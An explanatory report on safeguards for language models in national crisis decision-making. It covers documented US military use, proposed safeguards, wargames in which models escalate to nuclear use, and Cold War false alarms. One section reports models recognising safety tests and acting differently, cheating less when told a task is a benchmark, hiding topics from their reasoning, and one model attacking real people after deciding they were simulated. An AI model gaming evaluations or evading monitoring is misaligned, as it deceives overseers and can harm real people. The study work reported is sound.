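# Safeguards for using language models in national crisis decision-making

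## Where do language models enter crisis decisions, and which safeguards have been proposed?

Safeguards for language models in national crisis decision-making are the tests, rules and working habits a government uses to try to keep AI-written advice from misleading its leaders. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers, summaries and plans in response to instructions. Crisis decision-making is how leaders and their staffs choose a course of action under threat of war, with little time and incomplete information. In August 2023, the US Department of Defense set up a task force to look for low-risk uses of language models. By March 2026, newspapers were reporting that American commanders had used one in a war. On 5 June 2026, a new presidential memorandum replaced the one that had governed AI in US national security since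 October 2024.

*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) explains that language models are trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Their other abilities, from summarising a cable to drafting a plan, develop from that training and from later rounds in which people rate their answers. Their prose can read like the work of an informed writer even when it is false. If an officer asks for the strength of a brigade that no document mentions, the model may answer that it has no figure, or it may invent a plausible one and state it in the same tone as the true ones. Models summarise well, and in one comparison on news articles, which the 2024 paper cites, several of them matched human writers. But the paper warns that in an armed conflict, one invented detail in a summary could be catastrophic if senior officials act on it.

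### The path of a piece of advice

Leaders rarely see raw intelligence, such as satellite images and intercepted messages suggesting that troops are gathering near an ally's border. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, describes how intelligence reaches them in Britain. Officials set the questions, agencies collect material, "all-source" analysts weigh everything available, and the finished assessment goes to ministers and senior civil servants. AI can enter this process during collection or analysis.

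During collection, software can transcribe and translate intercepts and pick out the few that matter. An analyst can then have a language model condense several hundred reports into a page or draft the main judgements. The analyst adds a view of how far to believe them. Hughes and colleagues leave responsibility for the tool's accuracy and error rates with the body that produces the assessment.

Military or diplomatic staff then turn the assessment into options. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) give the example of a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks how the commander could deter an attack. The officer could also ask how Moscow would respond to each option. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could also help leaders notice when an opponent is acting out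 of fear, and when their own moves have caused that fear. Their argument appears in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a set of policy briefs from a project funded by Australia's Department of Defence.

Senior advisers then debate the staff paper. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts considered how an AI adviser might change this debate during a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The adviser might challenge the preferred plan or raise an option that nobody had considered. It might also slow the decision. When a hypothetical assistant offered the experts courses of action, they immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended them. The workshop was a discussion and measured nothing, but it counts against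 the common assumption that AI must speed decisions up.

The leader finally receives a few pages and a spoken briefing. By then, the report of the troop movement has been rewritten several times, and if a model dropped the word "possibly" in the first rewrite, nobody is likely to put it back. Leaders do treat AI findings with some caution. In interviews and a tabletop exercise, Hughes and colleagues found that senior British officials were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to explain their causes, and were more willing to trust an AI-derived finding when other sources supported it.

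### Documented use in 2025 and 2026

The case closest to this path is a CIA intelligence report generated by AI in 2025, the agency's first. Deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed it on 9 April 2026, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person took part in writing the report.

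The war with Iran is the best-known case. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations in the US air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). Hours before the campaign began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Staff probably reached Claude through Palantir's software platforms, which combine streams of intelligence and let analysts query a language model, according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026). As of 5 March, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), which also reports that Claude was used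 in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Officials have been more open about the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that combines many data feeds for intelligence and targeting. Senior US officials said that it helped to identify priority targets in Iran and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and later had roughly 80,000, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* But Maven is a platform, not a language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) surveys US defence contracts, separating explicit from inferred use of language models, and lists Maven under "inferred".

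Everyday staff work is the fourth case and has the most users. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had 1.5 million users by June 2026, and staff were using it to draft reports to Congress. Very little of this is crisis work, but it is where the people who would write the papers in a crisis develop their habits of using language models.

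Much else in the press is a plan or a prototype. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft for Thunderforge, a project to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. Drinkall describes it as a pilot for the Indo-Pacific and European commands. Ellis announced plans to give CIA analysts AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards. The simulated crises in which models have chosen to escalate, sometimes to nuclear use, are experiments by researchers.

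All four documented cases come from the United States, and the two involving Iran and Venezuela concern how to fight after a president had already decided to. None of these accounts shows a leader being given a model's text while deciding whether to go to war. The CIA's report comes closest, because intelligence reports are meant to inform such decisions.

### The failures that safeguards target

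Invented facts are the most familiar failure, but Elbaum and Panter also discuss omissions. These may be worse for a reader in a hurry because, unlike a false sentence, an omission leaves nothing on the page to check.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. One expert in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop compared having an AI system at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, where a junior analyst would probably keep quiet. For that reason, Chivvis and Kavanagh doubt that it is enough to have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a system's output takes effect. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis, in Erskine, add that organisations can build this bias into their procedures. If an organisation cuts the time for checking predictions because they are usually right, a sceptical individual can no longer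 do much to counter the bias.

A model may also follow the user's framing. It will tend to give reasons if an official asks why the opponent is preparing to attack, but might raise doubts if asked whether the opponent is preparing to attack. *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (2025) describes the resulting loop, in which a person settles on an early impression, a model that tends to agree repeats it, and the person grows more confident without new evidence.

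The obvious remedy is to check the answer against a second model, but this helps less when the models' errors are correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same questions more often than chance would produce. If two models are each wrong on one question in ten and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in a hundred. If they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, both will be wrong on one in ten, and their agreement gives the analyst no more information than either answer alone. Some overlap is plausible because, as Sarah Logan points out in Erskine, much of the training text comes from online sources, where English dominates.

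The last failure is losing the record of who reached each conclusion. For example, an analyst pastes a model's paragraph into a draft, a colleague edits it, a staff officer condenses it, and a month later no one can say whether a person or a machine first judged an attack likely. Keeping the model's output solves part of this problem. Erskine and Davis observe that such outputs are easy to document but very hard to explain, so a reviewer can find the sentence without being able to audit the step that produced it.

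### The proposals

Hughes and colleagues wrote a list of safeguards against these failures for the British assessment system in April 2024, and many later lists repeat parts of it. Solomon's Stanford policy memo, *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, contains the most detailed scheme for record-keeping. The memo would require an officer of at least lieutenant colonel's or naval commander's rank, or a civilian equivalent, to approve a model's output before anyone uses it in crisis planning. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) address policymaking in general and emphasize an office's ability to keep working without the model.

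The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review stated that a human would always remain "in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). That commitment covers less than it may seem to, because a launch order comes at the end of a long process, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* stresses. The process runs from detecting a possible attack, through assessment and advice, to the order and its execution, and a model could shape what a president believes long before the final step.

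| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Who proposed it first or most clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests before deployment, with suspension of models that fail on escalation | Dangerous or unpredictable advice | Drinkall for standard tests; Solomon for suspension |
| Official accreditation of AI systems for intelligence work | Insecure, biased or unreliable tools | Hughes and colleagues |
| Careful instructions and settings | Needlessly escalatory options | Elbaum and Panter |
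| Several independently built models for the same question | Errors peculiar to one model | No single clear originator |
| Checks against original sources | Invented facts | *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* |
| Standard wording for AI's limits, and a threshold for disclosing its use | Leaders unaware that a judgement rests on AI | Hughes and colleagues |
| A log of prompt, output and justification, with approval by a designated official | Loss of the record; evasion of responsibility | Solomon |
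| Capacity to do the work without the model | Dependence and loss of skill | *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* |
| A "challenge function" that routinely questions AI-assisted analysis | Automation bias and groupthink | Yee-Kuang Heng, in Erskine |
| Subject experts, rather than technicians, at the centre of the decision | Uninformed acceptance of output | Jenny Davis, in Erskine |
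| Training for leaders and staff, and expert briefings before high-stakes meetings | Misplaced trust | Hughes and colleagues |
| A human in the loop for nuclear use, and limits on what AI-assisted warning data may inform | Nuclear use through machine error | US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022; Benjamin Zala, in Erskine |
| An oversight body and reviews after errors | Repeated mistakes; unclear responsibility | Mitja Sienknecht and Ashley Deeks, in Erskine |
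| International norms for military AI | Misreading of an opponent's AI-driven moves | Chivvis and Kavanagh |

Some of these proposals are in tension. Hughes and colleagues want training to build leaders' trust in AI-assisted assessments, while Erskine wants it to teach them that a system's outputs are guesses from data. A good course could do both, but only if it gives officials a way to tell which outputs deserve trust, which is much harder to teach than general trust or general caution.

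Researchers also disagree about how restrictive safeguards should be. Elbaum and Panter call limits on national security use premature, arguing that governments will adopt the models anyway and that simple instructions can curb the models' worst tendencies. Hughes and colleagues favour a good deal of control, but warn that analysts who refuse to use AI may miss patterns in the data and so breach their own standard of comprehensive coverage. Safeguards can also slow decisions. Osonde Osoba, in Erskine, imagines a state whose review procedures take so long that they weaken its power to deter. Chivvis and Kavanagh accept that delay could give an opponent the initiative, but think some delay is worthwhile if leaders use the extra time to consider options they would otherwise have missed.

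## What do crisis simulations show, and can testing make a model safe to consult?

Most of the evidence that language models escalate crises comes from games in which a model plays a country. The model reads a description of the world, picks an action from a list, learns what the other countries did and picks again. These games show how far a model escalates when no person reviews its choices. When a staff officer asks a model for options, however, a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Researchers have hardly begun to study how much of the escalation seen in games would carry over into a leader's decision.

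### Models in charge of a country

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) introduced the game that later studies borrowed. One model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the state of the world for the next day. Each game began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat) and ran each simulation ten times. All five escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict sudden escalations. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was also the only model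 that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers, so that training probably reduces escalation.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. Experts and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's moves. In the written discussions, the simulated players hardly responded to one another. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, which makes them a poor substitute for a group of experts.

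Drinkall used a game of this kind to study how models choose targets. In 90 simulations set in three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall concludes that a military that picks a model also picks a level of legal and moral risk. A score for how much civilian harm a model would tolerate rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test limited to the first few turns would have missed the increase.

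*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War, through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were described in words without numbers to rank their severity. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

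Every game included nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These rates are rough, since they are consistent with 14 games per model and a single game would move a rate by seven points. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model ever chose any of the eight options that gave something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing. This finding is firmer than the rates because it holds across every turn. The game's design may partly explain it, since every contest ended with a winner and a loser, whereas governments can end a real crisis with a bargain that both sides present as a success.

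Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than anything else. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with about one in six games without one. It won 75% of its matches with a deadline but lost to every rival when there was none. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the plot may explain some of the difference. Still, an evaluator who had tried only the games without deadlines would have described GPT-5.2 as passive.

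Payne's games are also relevant to an officer who asks a model how Moscow would respond. The models usually forecast their rivals well, but they failed at some of the worst moments. Near the end of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. A human analyst could make the same mistake, and the models were forecasting other models rather than governments.

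### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

Elbaum and Panter think users can fix much of this themselves. They rebuilt Rivera and colleagues' game with the calm opening and one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. They expected Mistral to be hard to restrain because its makers had given it little training against harmful answers.

They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. A model assigns a probability to every candidate word. At temperature 1, the software picks a word at random according to those probabilities. At a lower temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the likelier words. Suppose an answer depends on a single word, with a 60% probability for "negotiate" and 40% for "mobilise". At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities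 become about 69% and 31%, and at 0.01 the answer is "negotiate" practically every time.

The second intervention added a few dozen words to instructions of about 1,800 words. One version summarised research on escalation. Another told the model to write private thoughts on how to reach its goals without provoking unwanted responses, and a third asked for private thoughts on how to de-escalate. The scores below are averages per nation, on a scale where an action such as opening peace talks scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60.

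| Version of the game | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of escalation research added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Private thoughts on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

These changes took little work and had large effects. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, although the original version had produced only about six across ten simulations. The nations still escalated over the 14 days, but less steeply. The summary of research had the smallest effect, though it is what a conscientious staff officer might think to add.

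The lower scores may not mean better advice. The game did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a nation that did nothing while a neighbour took its territory could score well. A low temperature also hides the model's other likely answers. In the example above, the officer would see "negotiate" every time and never learn that the model had assigned "mobilise" a 40% probability. Results from one small model also do not show that fifty words would restrain the larger models in Payne's games when a deadline approaches.

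Wording can also push the other way, for instance when an official describes the danger in strong terms.

### From playing a state to advising one

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to a staff adviser's work, asking them to recommend a course of action to a real state. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, one of the companies behind Thunderforge. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, drawing on scholarship about past crises. About half concerned escalation, and the rest covered arms control, the pursuit of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop other states from getting them. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which state was making the decision and adding different sentences. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

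In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how often a model's answers will do this. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons.

The low rate on single questions seems hard to reconcile with Payne's results, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the gap must come from the setting. Payne's models faced a rival that hit back, remembered earlier threats and could lose. Real crises have all of these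 features, which single questions lack, so a low rate on single questions offers little reassurance.

The answers also depended on which state was seeking advice. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states differ in doctrine and Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use. An earlier benchmark, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. It used older models and counted other kinds of force, but the two results together make it unsafe to assume that models are always more aggressive for the same states.

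Added sentences mattered less. Saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English.

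None of these experiments measured what a person decided after seeing a model's recommendation. Jensen and colleagues leave that to future work. Hughes and colleagues held a tabletop exercise with British officials, who are the right kind of people to study, but it provided evidence about their trust in AI-derived findings, which is only one step towards a decision. Experiments on automation bias come closer to measuring such decisions, because their participants decide with a machine's advice in front of them.

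A direct test would give officials the same crisis and intelligence, but randomly assign them staff papers written with or without a model. It could also vary how forceful the model's options were. An experienced official might strike out a nuclear threat at once, or might treat it as the extreme end of the normal range and settle on something harsher than they would have chosen unaided. Jensen and colleagues worry about the second possibility, because models that offer nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem ordinary.

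### What a crisis test would measure

Drinkall wants standard tests before deployment, and Solomon would suspend models that fail them. Such tests are fairly easy to write for some staff tasks. If a model summarizes 300 reports, for example, an examiner can check whether the summary kept words like "possibly" and whether every figure in it appears in a report.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, argue that militaries should limit a model to a defined set of tasks, test it on those tasks under varied conditions and tell users where it did badly. They worry about products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because users will use such a tool for tasks it hasn't been tested on. They also cite research showing that few of the older computer models of combat were adequately validated, apart from those based on physics, and that commanders were given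 them anyway.

Recommendations are harder to test because specialists disagree about the right answer. Jensen and colleagues therefore measure how a model's answers are distributed and what shifts them, rather than grading them. They first found that the answers are unstable. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The team shuffled the order of the options each time and ran every model at temperature 1. A lower temperature would probably have produced more agreement, but partly by hiding cases where a model was nearly split between options.

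A consistent model is not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. An average would make it look mild, but the 1.9% matters more to a government. A short test will often miss behaviour that rare. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in one run out of a hundred, a test of five runs will miss it 95% of the time. A tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

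Good results on one subject may not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it advised against arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The list of options can also distort results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

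A useful crisis test would therefore repeat each question many times and vary the state, the wording and the language. Based on the games, some scenarios should also run for many turns, and some should have a deadline. The test should include changes that ought to alter the advice, because consistency is a fault if, for example, a report of troop movements goes from "confirmed" to "unconfirmed" and the model still makes the same recommendation. Experts should answer the same questions, so that an evaluator can tell whether a rate such as 10% is high.

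Testing a model requires someone to decide what counts as failure. Jensen and colleagues do not say how much consistency is enough, and Solomon's proposal to suspend models cannot work until a government decides this. A passing result would also soon be out of date. Jensen and colleagues point out that their results hold only for the versions they tested, and that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare model. Tests therefore need to cover the full system that officers use, and to be repeated after every update.

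### When the model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as in testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives reason to doubt that. AISI, a government body that tests new models before their release, finds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

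In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) that evaluators were reading it. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, noted that a scenario was probably fictional.

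Crisis tests are probably among the easiest for a model to recognise. Few real users describe a standoff between "Actor A" and "Actor B" and then list five lettered options, with nuclear war as the last. A model that identifies a prompt as a likely safety test may give the restrained answer that testers seem to want, which makes the result weak evidence of the advice it would give staff in a real crisis.

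Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave differently, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal states, found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did measure an effect, using a task that tempted the model to cheat. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment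 took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found instead that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings and restrictions in tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. If crisis tests work the same way, they could make a model look either more or less restrained than it would be in a real crisis. A model that treats the scenario as a safety test might recommend restraint, while one that treats it as a test of strategic skill might try to win, as the models in Payne's games did.

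A model may also make the opposite mistake and take a real crisis for an exercise. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same rule would apply to a model that launches nuclear weapons in a wargame, even if it knew the wargame wasn't real.

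Testers could try to detect suspicion by reading the model's written reasoning, but AISI's findings cast doubt on that method too. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out, but advice on a crisis can be short, so monitoring may be less useful there.

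Evaluators can at least measure the problem by running every crisis prompt with and without a line saying that it is a test, and publishing the difference. They could also present scenarios as ordinary staff requests, with realistic cables attached. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, and a defence ministry could do the same for routine staff work, where it can collect thousands of real requests. It could not do this for nuclear crises, because they are too rare. Poor test results are therefore a sound reason to keep a model away from crisis work, but testing cannot establish how the model would advise in a real crisis.

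## What did governments change after computer false alarms in the Cold War?

Testing will miss some errors, so officials also need ways to catch errors in the output they receive. The United States and the Soviet Union had to do this in 1979, 1980 and 1983, when their missile-warning computers reported attacks that were not happening and officers had a few minutes to decide whether to believe the warnings. The US government investigated its false alarms at length, and its declassified papers show which safeguards already existed, which failed and which it added.

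### How a warning reached the leaders

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, ran the warning computers from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains how the system worked. Satellites looked for the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then looked for the missile itself. NORAD combined these reports and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles launched from submarines, also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers could check NORAD's results against the sensor data.

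A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it within 15 minutes of launch, according to Borning (1987). A missile from a submarine would have left even less time. Waiting for a second sensor therefore used up much of the time available for a decision.

When there were signs of a possible attack, the command posts conferred by telephone at one of three levels. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a missile attack conference brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats, along with thousands of routine ones. Four incidents led to a threat assessment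 conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

Both the conferences and the habit of seeking a second sensor were in use before the major alarms. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a call on 3 October 1979, when Odom was working at the White House. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, that a missile would land off Oregon. The Pentagon's duty officer considered calling the national security adviser and the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had picked up part of a rocket falling out of orbit. Odom could have put the president on the line instantly, but thought the data were too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

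### The test that looked like an attack

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the backup centre showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Crews in the underground launch centres for Minuteman nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified papers.

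The attack looked real because somebody had designed it to. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the screens showed unmistakable signs of an all-out strike, which earlier false warnings had not. Officers found the error by checking the sensors behind the combined display, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memo reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute, and a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's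 assessment came after eight minutes.

In a famous account, Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was awakened at 3 a.m. and came within a minute of calling Carter. But the November alarm came later in the morning, so either the hour is wrong or the story belongs to another alarm.

The false missiles came from an attack scenario that staff were using to test NORAD's computers. The test data had crossed into the live display in a way that nobody could explain, so the National Security Archive calls it a distortion to say, as newspapers did, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

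Brown told Carter that a new rule made a repeat impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, a radar's computer classified a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The new rule had not prevented these errors, but precautions taken before the second test let everyone recognise the second one at once. Staff had briefed all participants 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights and opened a voice line between the command posts.

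### The chip that counted missiles

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, so the bombers could escape if the attack was real. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's own screen stayed clear throughout, because its data arrived by another route. The president's flying command post taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980).

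Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under the procedures, such a conference also triggered other precautions. Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

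The suspected cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message so they could tell whether the lines were working. This message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The faulty chip, in a device that prepared messages for transmission, randomly replaced some zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

After the first June alarm, NORAD installed a software check to stop false warning messages, then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error returned, the new check failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the duty officers resolved the alarm without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

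### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported the launch of one American land-based missile, then four more. The satellites were working as designed, but sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarms. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and waited for corroborating evidence before passing the warning up the chain of command, but none came.

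NORAD's message checks would not have caught this error, because the computers had accurately transmitted a mistaken observation. Catching it required a different kind of sensor, or an officer willing to doubt a system that seemed to be working properly.

Much less is public about what the Soviet Union changed afterwards. During the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders. A few officers in a bunker would still have had to act, but the system relied on fewer people than the American one did. The National Security Archive traces Perimeter largely to Soviet fear of an attack on the leadership.

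### What the United States changed

The most expensive change was a separate test centre. NORAD spent $16 million to build a working equivalent of its warning computers outside the mountain, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Programmers could then test software, even under heavy load, on machines that were not connected to the live screens.

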